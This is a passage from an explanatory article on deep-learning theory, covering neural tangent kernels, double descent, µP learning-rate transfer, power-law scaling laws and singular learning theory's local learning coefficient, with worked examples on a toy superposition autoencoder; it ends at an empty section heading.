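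That requirement is harder to give up. Photographs and English text don't come from a network of the student's own design, and in real tasks the distribution of the target weights is unknown. The usual argument for studying network teachers is that a large enough network can approximate almost any function, but a teacher with random weights computes a function with little of the structure that makes real tasks learnable. Seung and colleagues found in 1992 that if no student can match the teacher exactly, the simple approximations generally predict the wrong shape for the learning curve. In that case there can be many equally good solutions separated by high barriers, and adding noise to the training can lower the error.

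The difference between sampling from the posterior and following gradient descent matters too, even in simple networks. Gabrié and colleagues review evidence from shallow networks trained on random patterns that efficient algorithms find rare solutions in dense regions, with many other solutions nearby, rather than the most common ones. In deep networks, such flat regions tend to go with better generalisation. A calculation that counts every solution equally therefore mostly describes solutions that these algorithms don't find.

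The theory's optimal error comes from averaging the predictions of many sampled students, but engineers usually train and use only one network. Even with an ideal sampler, a single student has twice that squared error, excluding noise in the outputs. Rudy Skerk, a member of the 2025 team, said that they had studied the best possible performance on a very specific task and now plan to find out whether practical training methods can reach it (Foffano, *How AI Learns*).

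The theory shows how neurons that start out interchangeable can specialize. But the number of order parameters grows combinatorially with the number of layers, unless the theorist chooses neurons that keep it small.

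## Very wide networks: predicting test error and transferring learning rates

Teacher–student calculations require a teacher of known form. Theorists can drop that requirement and predict how well a network will do on almost any target by letting its width, the number of neurons in each hidden layer, grow without limit. The same kind of analysis has produced a rule for setting the learning rates of large networks.

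Consider a network with one hidden layer of n neurons:

f(x) = (1/√n) Σ aᵢ φ(wᵢ·x)

wᵢ stands for the weights into neuron i, aᵢ for the weight out of it and φ for a nonlinear function. Before training, all the weights are random and independent. The n terms have random signs and partly cancel, so their sum is typically of size √n, and the factor 1/√n keeps the output at a moderate size. Averages over the neurons also vary less between random networks as the width grows. If a quantity varies by about 1 from neuron to neuron, its average varies by about 0.1 between networks with 100 neurons and by about 0.01 between networks with 10,000. An infinitely wide network therefore has the same averages whichever random weights it starts with.

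### Linearising a network around its initial weights

If the weights θ stay close to their initial values θ₀, a first-order expansion describes the network well:

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀)·(θ − θ₀)

This approximation is linear in the weights but can still be a complicated function of x. In a very wide network, it holds throughout training. The output's sensitivity to any one neuron's incoming weights is about 1/√n, and gradient descent moves those weights by a similar amount, so each neuron changes the output by about 1/√n × 1/√n = 1/n. These changes all push the output in the desired direction and add up to about 1 across n neurons, so the network can fit its data even though no neuron has changed much.

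In 2018, Arthur Jacot and colleagues showed that one function governs training in this limit, the neural tangent kernel:

K(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ₀)·∇f(x′; θ₀)

It measures how much a gradient step on example x′ changes the output for x. With squared error and small steps, the output changes at the rate

df(x)/dt = −Σ K(x, xᵢ)·[f(xᵢ) − yᵢ]

where the sum runs over the training inputs xᵢ and their labels yᵢ.

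Suppose two training examples have labels 3 and 1, the kernel is 1 between each example and itself and 0.5 between the two, and the network's outputs start at zero. The error in the average of the two outputs shrinks at a rate of 1 + 0.5 = 1.5, and the error in their difference at a rate of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. After one unit of time the outputs are 1.95 and 1.16, so the network has learned 78% of the average but only 39% of the difference.

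At the end of training, the network's output for any input is a weighted sum of that input's kernel values with the training examples. The weights are the ones that make the sum fit the training labels. In this example they are 3.33 and −0.67. If a new input has kernel values of 0.8 and 0.6 with the two training examples, the trained network's output is 3.33 × 0.8 − 0.67 × 0.6 = 2.27, which can be calculated without running the training. Statisticians call this method kernel regression and studied it long before anyone connected it with wide networks.

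### Test error from the kernel and the target

The average and the difference in that example are the kernel's eigenvectors, and 1.5 and 0.5 are their eigenvalues. Over a distribution of inputs, a kernel has many eigenfunctions, each with an eigenvalue λₖ, and the network learns those with large eigenvalues first. The target is a sum of these eigenfunctions with coefficients vₖ.

From 2020 onwards, several groups derived equivalent formulas for the test error, some of them with the replica method. For a network that fits m training examples exactly, the share of eigenfunction k that it learns is

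Lₖ = λₖ/(λₖ + κ)

with κ chosen so that all the Lₖ add up to m. The expected squared error on a new example, with label noise of variance σ², is then approximately

[m/(m − ΣLₖ²)] · [Σ(1 − Lₖ)²vₖ² + σ²]

The fractions of each eigenfunction that the network learns add up to m, the number of training examples, so the test error depends on whether the target lies in the eigenfunctions that are learned well. Suppose ten eigenfunctions have eigenvalue 1, a thousand have eigenvalue 0.001, and there are 50 noiseless examples. Then κ is about 0.024, and the network learns 98% of each of the ten and 4% of each of the thousand. For a target of total size 1, the test error is about 0.0007 if the target lies entirely in the first group and 1.19 if it lies entirely in the second, which is worse than always predicting zero.

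Simon and colleagues report that such calculations accurately predict the test error of linearised networks on arbitrary targets, once they account for the structure of the inputs. This is a stronger result than teacher–student theory gives for real data, but it applies only while the linear approximation holds.

### Why the error peaks at one parameter per example

Large neural networks often have enough parameters to fit their training data exactly and still predict well, although textbooks long taught that a model with too many parameters fits the noise in its data and predicts badly. In 2019, Mikhail Belkin and colleagues described a pattern that covers both cases and called it double descent. As a model gains parameters, its test error falls, rises to a peak where the model can only just fit its training data, and then falls again.

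Ordinary linear regression shows the peak. Suppose the features are independent with variance 1 (isotropic), the target's total signal is 1, and the labels have noise of variance 0.25. When several solutions fit the data exactly, take the one with the smallest weights, which gradient descent finds if it starts from zero. Let γ be the number of parameters per example. In a large problem, the error beyond the unavoidable noise is

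- 0.25γ/(1 − γ) if γ is below 1
- (1 − 1/γ) + 0.25/(γ − 1) if γ is above 1

The second line follows from the kernel formula with equal eigenvalues. Its first term is the signal that the model misses, and its second term is the error from fitting noise.

| Parameters per example | Missed signal | Fitted noise | Total | Smallest variance in the training data | Total with the best penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
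| 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.086 | 0.18 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 2.25 | 2.25 | 0.003 | 0.35 |
| 1.1 | 0.09 | 2.50 | 2.59 | 0.002 | 0.43 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.17 | 0.64 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.06 | 0.86 | 1.53 | 0.85 |

The fifth column explains the peak. With one weight and one example, the fitted weight equals the true one plus noise/x, so an input of x = 0.1 multiplies the noise by ten. With many weights, the same thing happens along any combination of features that varies little in the training data. When there are about as many parameters as examples, some combination almost always has a variance near zero, yet the model has to use it to fit the labels exactly. With many more parameters than examples, the model can fit the noise by spreading it over many small weights.

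More data can therefore make the predictions worse. With 100 parameters, going from 50 examples to 91 raises the error from 0.75 to 2.59, and going to 200 lowers it to 0.25. Using the best penalty on large weights (ridge regression, errors in the last column) removes the peak, so the peak comes from fitting noisy labels exactly, not from having many parameters.

In this example, the error during the second descent stays above its value at 0.5 parameters per example, and it rises again past two parameters per example. Extra features don't help here because the same signal is spread over more of them. A wider neural network can often represent the target better, so its error can fall lower in the second descent than in the first.

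### Lazy networks and networks that learn features

In this limit, the change in each neuron during training shrinks to zero as the width grows, and so does the change in the hidden layer's response to any given input. The network learns new ways to combine its initial random features but no new features. Lénaïc Chizat and colleagues called this lazy training.

Lazy learning can require far more data than feature learning. Suppose inputs have 1,000 dimensions and the target is the square of the input's component in one unknown direction. A kernel that treats all directions alike needs roughly 500,000 examples, because it has to fit a coefficient for each of about 500,000 quadratic functions. A network that can turn its neurons towards the right direction has to find only about 1,000 numbers. Theorists have proved for several targets of this kind that networks that learn features need fewer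 examples than kernels do. Lazy training still has some practical relevance. Simon and colleagues cite evidence that fine-tuning a language model, which means training it further on a narrower task, comes close to the linear regime.

Changing a constant α that multiplies the network's output can switch training between the two regimes. To raise the final output by 1, the output before multiplication has to rise by about 0.03 if α is 30, but by 10 if α is 0.1. In an experiment that Simon and colleagues reproduce from Chizat's work, a student network with 200 hidden neurons learns from a teacher network with three, on two-dimensional inputs. With α = 30, the student's weights hardly move, although the loss falls. With α = 0.1, they grow and cluster around the directions of the teacher's three neurons.

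For infinitely wide networks, theorists get the same effect by replacing the factor 1/√n with 1/n and raising the learning rate to match. The initial output is then zero because the random terms cancel, and the network can produce a non-zero output only if each neuron changes by a finite amount. This is called the feature-learning, or rich, regime. It is harder to solve because the kernel changes during training, so theorists have to track how the whole population of neurons evolves.

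A network of two weights, with output uvx, shows how differently such training can proceed. Suppose the correct value of the product a = uv is s and the weights start equal and small. Gradient descent on half the squared error, with inputs of variance 1, gives

da/dt = 2a(s − a)

Growth is slow while a is small, then fast, then slow again near s. Suppose two such pairs learn separate parts of a task, with s = 2 and s = 1, and both start at a = 0.001. The larger part is half learned at time 1.9, when the smaller has reached only 4% of its final value. The smaller is half learned at time 3.5. Andrew Saxe and colleagues found in 2014 that deep linear networks learn the parts of a task one after another in this way. A lazy network would also learn the larger part first if its eigenvalue were larger, but without the long plateau and sudden rise.

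### When is a network wide enough to be a kernel?

Real networks have finite width, and several groups have calculated how this changes the Bayesian posterior, which is the Gibbs distribution over weights from the teacher–student problem. These calculations are also relevant to training because, as *Critical feature learning in deep neural networks* (2024) notes, the posterior can be viewed as the result of training with stochastic Langevin dynamics, which is gradient descent with added noise.

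*Gibbs Measures from Deep Shaped Multilayer Perceptrons* (*Physical Review Letters*, February 2026) gives a criterion for when a network with L layers of width N, trained on P examples, predicts like a fixed kernel. If LP/N tends to zero as all three grow, the posterior makes the same predictions as a fixed kernel. If the ratio tends to a positive number, the kernel depends on the training data. A network with 10 layers, 1,000 examples and a width of one million has a ratio of 0.01. At a width of 10,000 the ratio is 1, although the network is still a thousand times wider than it is deep.

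The ratio arises because the kernel varies between random networks of finite width. Each layer adds a random fluctuation with a variance of about 1/N, so the total variance over L layers is about L/N. The posterior gives more weight to kernels that suit the labels, and this weighting becomes stronger as P grows.

Hanin and Zlokapa (2024), in *Bayesian Inference with Deep Weakly Nonlinear Networks*, derive the resulting change in the features. They use layers that are almost linear, with the activation function t + ψt³/(3L), so that the nonlinearity builds up over the whole depth. With an ordinary activation function such as tanh, the signal in a very deep random network fades away. When LP/N is small, and for data of a suitable form, finite width has the effect of multiplying the features x of each input by

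1 + constant × (LP/N) × xᵀΣx

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the features. The term xᵀΣx is large for inputs that lie along directions in which the data vary a lot, so the network rescales inputs according to how typical they are. This is a modest form of feature learning. It doesn't produce a neuron that detects a particular thing.

Depth can help or hurt, depending on the data. In a deep linear network at zero temperature, a larger LP/N always raises the probability that the model gives to the data, or equivalently lowers the Bayesian free energy. In nonlinear networks, Hanin and Zlokapa find that this happens only if the variance is spread over enough directions and the target lies mainly along the leading ones. Hanin and Jiang (2026), in *Bayesian Inference with Shaped Deep Non-linear MLPs*, make the approach rigorous and extend it to smooth activation functions and versions of ReLU,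 a function that sets negative inputs to zero. They let width and depth grow before the number of examples, and have not proved that another order gives the same result.

All these results require fewer training examples than input dimensions. Hanin and Zlokapa call this a significant restriction and say they do not know how to remove it. Language models don't meet this requirement, because they train on vastly more tokens than they have dimensions. The explicit formulas also hold only to first order, so they can predict when a network stops behaving like a fixed kernel but can't describe its behavior far beyond that point.

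Bayesian neural networks can learn features at infinite width as well as at finite width. *Adaptive kernel predictors from feature-learning infinite limits of neural networks* (2025) achieves this by multiplying the loss by a factor proportional to the width. Without that factor, the prior overwhelms the data as the number of weights grows.

### One learning rate for every width

Engineers have to choose a learning rate before they train a large network, and trying several on the full-sized model often takes too much compute. They would rather find the best rate on a small model and reuse it, but with the usual settings this fails because the best rate falls as the width grows. In *Tensor Programs V* (2022), Greg Yang, Edward Hu and colleagues proposed a remedy using maximal update parametrisation (µP), a set of scaling rules that Yang and Hu had derived earlier.

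The paper illustrates the problem using a linear network that has one input, one output and n hidden neurons, f(x) = Σ vᵢuᵢx. In the standard set-up, each uᵢ starts with variance 1 and each vᵢ with variance 1/n, which gives a moderate output. One gradient step with learning rate 1 adds θuᵢ to each vᵢ and θvᵢ to each uᵢ, where θ depends on the data and the error. The coefficient of x now contains the term θΣuᵢ², which is about θn because each uᵢ² averages 1. If θ is 0.1, this term is about 10 at a width of 100 and about 1,000 at a width of 10,000.

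Dividing the learning rate by n prevents the explosion, but then the first layer hardly moves and the network is lazy again. µP gives the layers different rates. It initializes each vᵢ with variance 1/n² and multiplies the learning rate of v by 1/n and of u by n. The change in v then contributes (θ/n)Σuᵢ², or about θ, to the output. The change in u contributes θnΣvᵢ², which is also about θ, so both layers learn at every width.

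The general principle is that n random terms add up to about √n, whereas n terms that point the same way add up to about n. Initial weights are random, but gradient steps are correlated with the signals passing through the network, so the two need different scaling. Most language models use the optimiser Adam, which adjusts each weight's step so that its size is close to the learning rate whatever the size of the gradient. For Adam, the rules for width n are:

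| Weights | Initial variance, standard | Initial variance, µP | Learning rate, standard | Learning rate, µP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | constant | constant | constant | constant |
| Hidden | 1/n | 1/n | constant | 1/n |
| Output | 1/n | 1/n² | constant | 1/n |

When the width increases from 128 to 2,048, for example, the learning rate of the hidden weights falls to one-sixteenth of its original value. Transformers also need a change to attention. An attention head compares two lists of d numbers by multiplying them entry by entry and adding the products. µP divides this sum by d instead of √d because training makes the two lists correlated.

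In *Tensor Programs V*, the best learning rate for a small image classifier shifted about tenfold under the standard rules as the width grew from 256 to 8,192, but did not shift under µP. In larger experiments on language models, settings tuned on a model with 13 million parameters were used to train BERT-large, which has 350 million, and gave better results than the published ones. The tuning took about as much compute as training BERT-large once. Settings tuned on a 40-million-parameter model also beat the published results of the 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3, and the tuning took 7% as much compute as the final training run.

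Beating published results shows that the transferred settings were good, but not that they were the best. Checking that requires trying several learning rates on the large model too. Lingle (2024), in *An Empirical Study of μP Learning Rate Transfer*, did so independently for transformers with 24 layers and widths of 128, 512 and 2,048. The largest had 1.2 billion parameters, and he trained it on 33 billion tokens. He tested five learning rates on each model, from 1/4 down to 1/1,024.

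Under µP, the best learning rate was the same at all three widths. In a standard transformer, it fell as width increased, from 1/64 to 1/256 to 1/1,024, the lowest rate tried. The widest standard model had a loss of 7.25 at the narrowest model's best rate, compared with 2.74 at its own. The best rate under µP also transferred across widths with a different learning rate schedule, with batches four times larger or smaller, and with several popular changes to the MLP and attention layers. It transferred again in a larger experiment, with up to 10 billion parameters and 190 billion tokens. However, neighbouring rates in the smaller tests differed by a factor of four, so a moderate drift in the best rate could have gone unnoticed.

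It failed in a few common settings:

- **Trainable gains.** Many transformers rescale their internal signals by learned factors. With these, the best rate did not transfer reliably, but leaving them out did no harm to the largest models.
- **Weight decay.** With the usual version of this technique, which steadily shrinks the weights, the smallest model's best rate did not carry over to the larger ones. Lingle suggests leaving weight decay out when tuning the small model.
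- **The Lion optimiser.** The smallest model's best rate did not transfer from a single run, but it did when Lingle averaged over three random seeds.
- **The standard attention scale.** Lingle kept d at 128 at every width, so dividing by √d instead of d should not have affected transfer. It did, until he used higher numerical precision and averaged over three seeds.

µP describes how quantities scale when the width is large and allows any constant factor, but at a width of 128 the constants matter, as the last failure shows. Lingle also found that transfer worked even when the output weights had their standard initial variance, so not every part of the rule seems necessary in practice. Simon and colleagues acknowledge that the theory does not fully explain why transfer works so well at ordinary widths. In practice, transfer depends on how quickly the best settings stabilise as the width grows,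 and recent work attributes this to a small set of statistics that settle early.

### Why do losses fall as power laws?

µP tells an engineer how to train a bigger model, but not how much better the bigger model will be. For that, engineers rely on scaling laws, which they find by experiment. Over a wide range, the part of the test loss that can still be removed falls as a power of the amount of data, P^(−α), and similar laws hold for the number of parameters and the amount of computation. If α is 0.185, ten times as much data removes 35% of that excess loss. If it is 0.141, it removes 28%.

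In kernel regression, if the kernel's eigenvalues and the target's coefficients fall off as power laws, so does the test error, and theorists can calculate its exponent from theirs. But language models learn their own features, so a fixed kernel describes them poorly. Other proposed explanations involve the dimension of the data, the way networks pack many features into few neurons, or skills whose frequencies follow a power law. As of April 2026, Simon and colleagues knew of no framework that could robustly predict the exponents from the data and the architecture.

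They do mention recent progress by Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*. This theory concerns models that are large enough and trained for long enough that only the amount of text limits them. It needs two measurements:

1. The correlation between tokens that are n places apart falls roughly as n^(−β).
2. An ideal predictor that sees the previous n tokens still has some uncertainty about the next one. As n grows, this uncertainty approaches its limit roughly as n^(−γ).

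An estimate of a correlation from P tokens has a random error of about 1/√P, so the model can detect correlations only up to the distance at which n^(−β) is about 1/√P. This distance is P^(1/(2β)). If the model makes good use of everything within it, the remaining excess loss is the uncertainty at that distance, which is proportional to

P^(−γ/(2β))

Cagnetta and colleagues tested the formula on TinyStories, a set of simple stories written by language models, and on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles.

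| Text | β | γ | Predicted exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories | 0.88 | 0.325 | 0.185 ± 0.013 |
| WikiText | 0.94 | 0.265 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |

For TinyStories, ten times as much text should let a model use about 3.7 times as much context. In small transformers trained from scratch on different amounts of text, the losses fell at about the predicted rates. In more detail, the theory also predicts how the curves of loss against amount of text are related across context lengths n. They should fall onto a single curve when the amount of text is divided by n^(2β) and the loss by n^(−γ), and they very nearly did.

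This is impressive for a formula with no parameters fitted to the scaling curve, but its inputs partly depend on neural networks. Most long sequences occur only once, so counting can't give the uncertainty for long contexts, and the team instead estimated γ from the losses of trained models. They used how the loss varies with context length rather than with the amount of text, and several architectures gave consistent values. For WikiText, they also had to choose which part of the correlation curve to fit, because it follows one power law up to about 32 tokens and another beyond that.

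The theory assumes that a model quickly learns to use whatever context it can detect, and whether this holds depends on the architecture. The team checked the assumption for contexts of up to 12 tokens and expects it to fail for kernels and shallow networks. The usable context reached only a few tens of tokens in all the experiments. Commercial models train on trillions of tokens with contexts of more than 100,000, and nobody knows whether the same mechanism limits them. The theory also leaves out the exponents for model size and computation, which matter just as much when a company decides what to build.

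### A mechanics of learning

Simon and colleagues see results like these as the beginnings of a science they call learning mechanics, by analogy with classical and statistical mechanics. It would study how networks change during training, describe them with a few aggregate quantities, and predict their average behaviour, whereas older learning theory proved worst-case guarantees. Their evidence comes from solvable models, infinite limits, simple empirical laws, theories of training settings such as µP, and patterns that recur across architectures and datasets.

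One of their better examples of an empirical law concerns the sharpness of the loss, its curvature in the steepest direction. In a valley with curvature h, a gradient step with learning rate η multiplies the distance from the bottom by 1 − ηh. If h is greater than 2/η (200 for a learning rate of 0.01), each step overshoots by more than the last. When researchers train networks on the full dataset at every step, the sharpness tends to rise to about 2/η and then stay there. Theorists can explain why it stops rising, and recent equations closely match the paths that the weights take, but nobody has a quantitative explanation of why it rises in realistic networks.

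Much of the programme depends on what Simon and colleagues call the discretization hypothesis, the belief that practical networks are noisy, finite approximations to infinite ones, as a computer's grid approximates a continuous fluid. They say that a general benefit that only finite size can provide would refute it. Finite width is what lets the networks in the Bayesian results adapt to their data, but this does not refute the hypothesis, because a rescaled infinite network also learns features.

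Sceptics see little evidence that the theory is useful. They argue that most of its successes explain results experimenters already had, and that its only clear practical products are scaling rules like µP, which engineers could find by experiment or derive from a toy model. The two-layer calculation above supports them on this last point, since it reaches the main idea with a linear network and a few lines of algebra. The full theory also shows that, as width grows, every choice of scaling exponents gives either lazy training or feature learning, unless training blows up or leaves the network unchanged. No toy model could rule out a better third option in this way, but an engineer who only wants a working rule might not need that result.

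Some argue that theories of training have become sophisticated without explaining much about large language models, so the next step must be a theory of data. Cagnetta's formula gives this view some support, because its exponent depends only on statistics of the text. But the formula works only for networks that learn quickly within their usable context, and what a model learns from any dataset also depends on the model.

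Simon and colleagues compare learning mechanics to physics and mechanistic interpretability to biology, and expect each to help the other. If the fields divide this way, learning mechanics would not reveal which algorithm a particular network has learned, so it could not by itself be used to audit one. Sceptics who care about that question point to a much simpler theory, a toy model of how a small network stores more features than it has neurons. This model led to sparse autoencoders, a tool for separating such features in large language models.

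## A small autoencoder and the local learning coefficient

The toy model that led to sparse autoencoders is small enough to draw on paper, which makes it a good place to learn singular learning theory. Nelson Elhage and colleagues built it for *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) to study superposition, the storing of more features than there are neurons. It is an autoencoder, a network that has to reproduce its input after passing it through a narrow middle layer. Take a version with six inputs, two hidden units and six outputs:

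output = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

W is a 2×6 weight matrix, and b is a vector of six biases. Each column of W is a two-dimensional vector that represents one feature. In every example, one randomly chosen feature has a value between 0 and 1, and the other five are zero.

Two hidden units can store four such features without error. Suppose the features' arrows have length 1 and point north, east, south and west, and the biases are zero. When the east feature is on, each output depends on how far its own arrow points east. The east output equals the input, the north and south outputs are zero, and the west output would be negative, so ReLU sets it to zero. A fifth arrow must make an acute angle with at least one of the others, and each of those two features then partly switches on the other's output. Negative biases reduce this interference but make the stored features' outputs somewhat less accurate.

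### Why counting parameters fails

The network has 12 weights and 6 biases. The Bayesian information criterion would give it a complexity of 18/2 = 9, which assumes that the loss rises in all 18 directions from a single best setting. But the weights affect the output only through the lengths of the arrows and the angles between them, so rotating all six arrows together doesn't change the output. The best settings therefore form a closed curve instead of a point. If the network ignores a feature, with an arrow of length zero and a negative bias, the output for that feature is zero whether the bias is −1 or −100.

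*The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) formally defines regular and singular models. A model is regular if different parameters always give different probability distributions and its Fisher information matrix is positive definite everywhere, which means every small change to the parameters alters the predictions to first order. A model that fails either condition is singular, and neural networks fail both.

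### How quickly good settings become rare

The learning coefficient λ replaces the parameter count. It is the exponent in the rule that the volume of settings within ε of the lowest loss shrinks roughly as ε^λ. The coefficient is called local (the LLC) when the volume covers only the neighbourhood of one solution. For a few simple losses, with each parameter between −1 and 1, the volume is easy to work out:

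| Loss | Parameters | Volume within ε of the minimum, for small ε | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| w² | 1 | 2ε^(1/2) | 1/2 |
| w⁴ | 1 | 2ε^(1/4) | 1/4 |
| u² + v² | 2 | πε | 1 |
| (u + v)² | 2 | 4ε^(1/2) | 1/2 |
| u²v⁴ | 2 | 8ε^(1/4) | 1/4 |

The first and third rows are regular, so λ is half the number of parameters. The valley for w⁴ has a flatter floor, so making the tolerance 100 times stricter shrinks the interval of good settings by a factor of only 3.2, compared with 10 for w². For (u + v)², the good settings form a strip along the line v = −u, and only the strip's width shrinks, so the second parameter adds nothing to λ. In the last row, an example from Lau and colleagues, the good settings form a cross whose arms taper at different rates, and the wider arm determines λ.

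Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, describe λ as the number of extra bits needed to specify a setting that is half as far from the best one. Lau and colleagues prove that λ stays the same under any smooth, invertible change of variables. The curvature of the loss can change, so it is an unreliable measure of how flat a minimum is.

Counting the directions in which the loss has curvature doesn't give λ either. Varadarajan, More and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetries and Singularities*, calculated exact coefficients for an attention head that learns from a teacher head. The head computes its scores from the product of two weight matrices. If each matrix is 10 by 4, there are 80 weights, and λ would be half that number, 40, in a regular model. Their formula gives λ = 32 if the teacher's product has rank 4, the maximum, 25.5 if it has rank 2, and 18 if it is zero. The same head therefore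 has a lower coefficient when it learns something simpler. At rank 2, the loss has curvature in 36 directions, which contribute 18 to λ. It is perfectly flat in another 12, which contribute nothing. In the remaining 32, the loss is flat to second order but eventually rises, and these directions contribute 7.5 instead of the 16 they would in a regular model. The formula holds where the unused columns of both matrices are zero, and it assumes that any change to the product changes the predictions.

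### From volume to free energy

The link with Bayesian free energy takes two steps. After n examples, a setting whose loss is higher than the minimum by much more than 1/n has a negligible posterior probability, because its disadvantage is multiplied by n. The posterior weight of a solution is therefore about exp(−nL), where L is its loss, times the volume of settings within 1/n of it, which is about n^(−λ). Taking minus the logarithm gives nL + λ log n. Watanabe's full expansion for the neighbourhood of one solution is

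Fₙ = nL + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + terms that stay bounded as n grows

Here m, the multiplicity, is a whole number that is usually 1. It is 2 for the loss u²v², for instance.

Suppose solution A has a loss 0.01 higher than solution B, but its λ is lower by 5. The posterior gives A more weight as long as 0.01n is less than 5 log n, which holds until n is about 4,170. At 1,000 examples, A's higher loss adds 10 to its free energy relative to B's, and its lower λ subtracts 35. At 10,000 examples, the figures are 100 and 46. The bounded terms can shift the crossover, for example to about 4,510 if they add 3 to B's free energy.

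If two solutions have the same loss, the one with the lower λ is more probable for any large n, by odds of roughly n to the power of the difference in λ. With 1,000 examples and a difference of 1.5, the odds are about 32,000 to 1.

### Pentagons and hexagons in the posterior

Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, looked for such crossovers in the autoencoder with six features. They proved that regular polygons are critical points of the loss, where the gradient is zero. The hexagon represents all six features. In the pentagon, for example, five arrows of equal length point to the corners and the sixth has length zero. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) calls solutions that leave out some features, as the pentagon does, partial representations.

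| Solution | Features stored | Loss | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square, one ignored feature with a positive bias | 4 | 0.1042 | about 5 (estimated) |
| Pentagon | 5 | 0.0687 | 7 |
| Pentagon, ignored feature with a positive bias | 5 | 0.0618 | 8.5 |
| Hexagon | 6 | 0.0482 | 8.5 |

Ignoring a feature adds 0.056 to the loss, so most of the pentagon's loss comes from the missing sixth feature. The hexagon represents all six features, but its arrows are only 60° apart. When one feature has the value 1, the output for each of its two neighbours is about 0.25 instead of zero.

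The coefficient λ in each of the last three rows is half the number of constrained directions. The hexagon can vary freely only by rotating, which leaves 17 constrained directions and a λ of 8.5. In the pentagon, the sixth arrow and its bias are also free to vary within limits. This removes three more constrained directions, leaving 14 and a λ of 7. The third row describes a pentagon that outputs a constant 1/12 for the ignored feature, the feature's average value. This constant lowers the loss a little, but the sixth arrow and bias must then have exact values, so λ rises back to 8.5.

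To predict when the posterior moves from the pentagon to the hexagon, Chen and colleagues also needed the bounded terms, which are poorly understood. They assumed that the prior contributes most of them. Their prior is a normal distribution centred on zero, which disfavours large weights, and the hexagon has longer arrows and larger biases. This adds 2.75 to its free energy relative to the pentagon. The crossover is then where

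0.02055n = 1.5 log n + 2.75

or about n = 601.

They tested the prediction by drawing samples from the posterior. For each sample size, they generated ten datasets, ran six chains of 5,000 steps on each, and classified the samples by counting the corners of the polygon and the positive biases. The hexagon overtook the pentagon between 600 and 700 examples. Below 400 examples, the classification was unreliable.

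This is a real test, because the crossover could have happened elsewhere or not at all. But the agreement supports the whole calculation more than its two leading terms, which alone put the crossover at about 445. The correction for the prior moved the prediction into the observed range. The paper as printed is also inconsistent, because its probability model has half the squared error in the exponent, while the losses in its table are the whole squared error. With the factor of one half, the predicted crossover would be near 1,300, so the agreement depends on the sampler having used the whole squared error.

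### The same shapes in gradient descent

The team trained the network with stochastic gradient descent on 1,000 examples. In one set of runs, they started it close to a square so that it would pass through high-loss solutions early on. In another, they started 400 runs from posterior samples for n = 100. In both sets, the loss stayed on plateaus for long periods and dropped suddenly between them. The loss on each plateau matched that of a known polygon, and the estimated λ jumped up during most of the drops. Only about a quarter of the 30 random seeds in the first set showed any such transition.

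The longest sequence of transitions went from a square through another square to the pentagon, and then to the pentagon with a positive bias. The other sequences ran between variants of the square. No run went from the pentagon to the hexagon. By the free energy formula, the hexagon is about 1,700 times as probable as the pentagon at n = 1,000, so the results of gradient descent differ from the posterior even in this tiny network. A barrier between the two solutions could explain the difference, because a region's posterior probability doesn't depend on whether a path leads there.

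Chen and colleagues conclude that a posterior transition need not appear in training. Their Bayesian antecedent hypothesis is that when training jumps from one solution to another, the posterior usually also has a crossover between the same two solutions at some sample size. Since a jump lowers the loss, the hypothesis requires λ to rise in most cases. Their free energy curves agree with the hypothesis for all but two of the observed jumps, and the analysis of those two was inconclusive.

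The evidence for the hypothesis is weaker than it may look. The hypothesis doesn't require either of the two solutions in a jump to dominate the posterior. By the formula, the pentagon with a positive bias becomes more probable than the plain pentagon at about 1,600 examples, when the hexagon is already far more probable than both. Most of the observed jumps also involve squares, where the loss isn't analytic, although the theory requires it to be. For squares with six features, the team had no exact values of λ and used estimates with large errors. Gradient descent never made the only crossover that the team confirmed by sampling.

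Ordinary training dynamics offers a simpler explanation for the staircases. As in Saxe's deep linear networks, gradient descent can slow down near one saddle point of the loss after another, and the network learns one more part of the task each time. In the toy model, the number of corners already shows how complex a solution is. λ might be more useful in networks where nobody knows the shapes in advance because, unlike many earlier measures of complexity, it doesn't have to be designed for the task.

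Elhage and colleagues expected superposition to occur in real networks but were much less certain about the geometry and the learning dynamics, which Chen and colleagues studied.

### Measuring λ by shaking the weights

Nobody can calculate the volume of good settings directly in a network with millions of weights. Lau and colleagues estimate λ by letting the weights wander near a trained solution w* and measuring how much the loss rises. The weights follow a localised tempered posterior:

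p(w) ∝ exp(−nLₙ(w)/log n − (γ/2)·|w − w*|²)

Lₙ is the loss on the training data. The first term is the tempered posterior at temperature log n, and the second is like a spring of stiffness γ that pulls the weights back towards w*. The estimate is

λ̂ = (n/log n) · [average of Lₙ(w) − Lₙ(w*)]

This works for the same reason that each degree of freedom in a classical gas has an average energy of half the temperature. If the volume of states with energy below E grows as E^λ, the average energy at temperature T is λT. The loss w² gives T/2, as in the gas, and w⁴ gives T/4. Here the energy is n times the excess loss and the temperature is log n, so dividing the average energy by log n gives λ.

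The sampler is stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). It takes the usual steps of stochastic gradient descent, but also pulls the weights slightly back towards w* and adds random noise scaled to the step size. The program discards the early steps and averages the loss over the rest. Each step takes about as much computation as an ordinary training step.

Lau and colleagues tested the estimator on deep linear networks, which multiply their input by a series of matrices with no nonlinear function in between. These networks compute only linear functions but are highly singular, and Miki Aoyagi had derived their exact learning coefficients. The estimates closely followed the exact values in networks with up to 100 million parameters, including at minima that gradient descent found. This is strong evidence that the method can work at scale, but only for a family of networks whose singularities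 come from multiplying matrices.

The true local learning coefficient is unknown for ordinary networks, so estimates of it are useful mainly for comparison. In ResNet18, an image classifier, higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum were all associated with lower estimates and better test accuracy. Training loss could not have shown this difference because it fell to zero in most runs.

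### When the estimates go wrong

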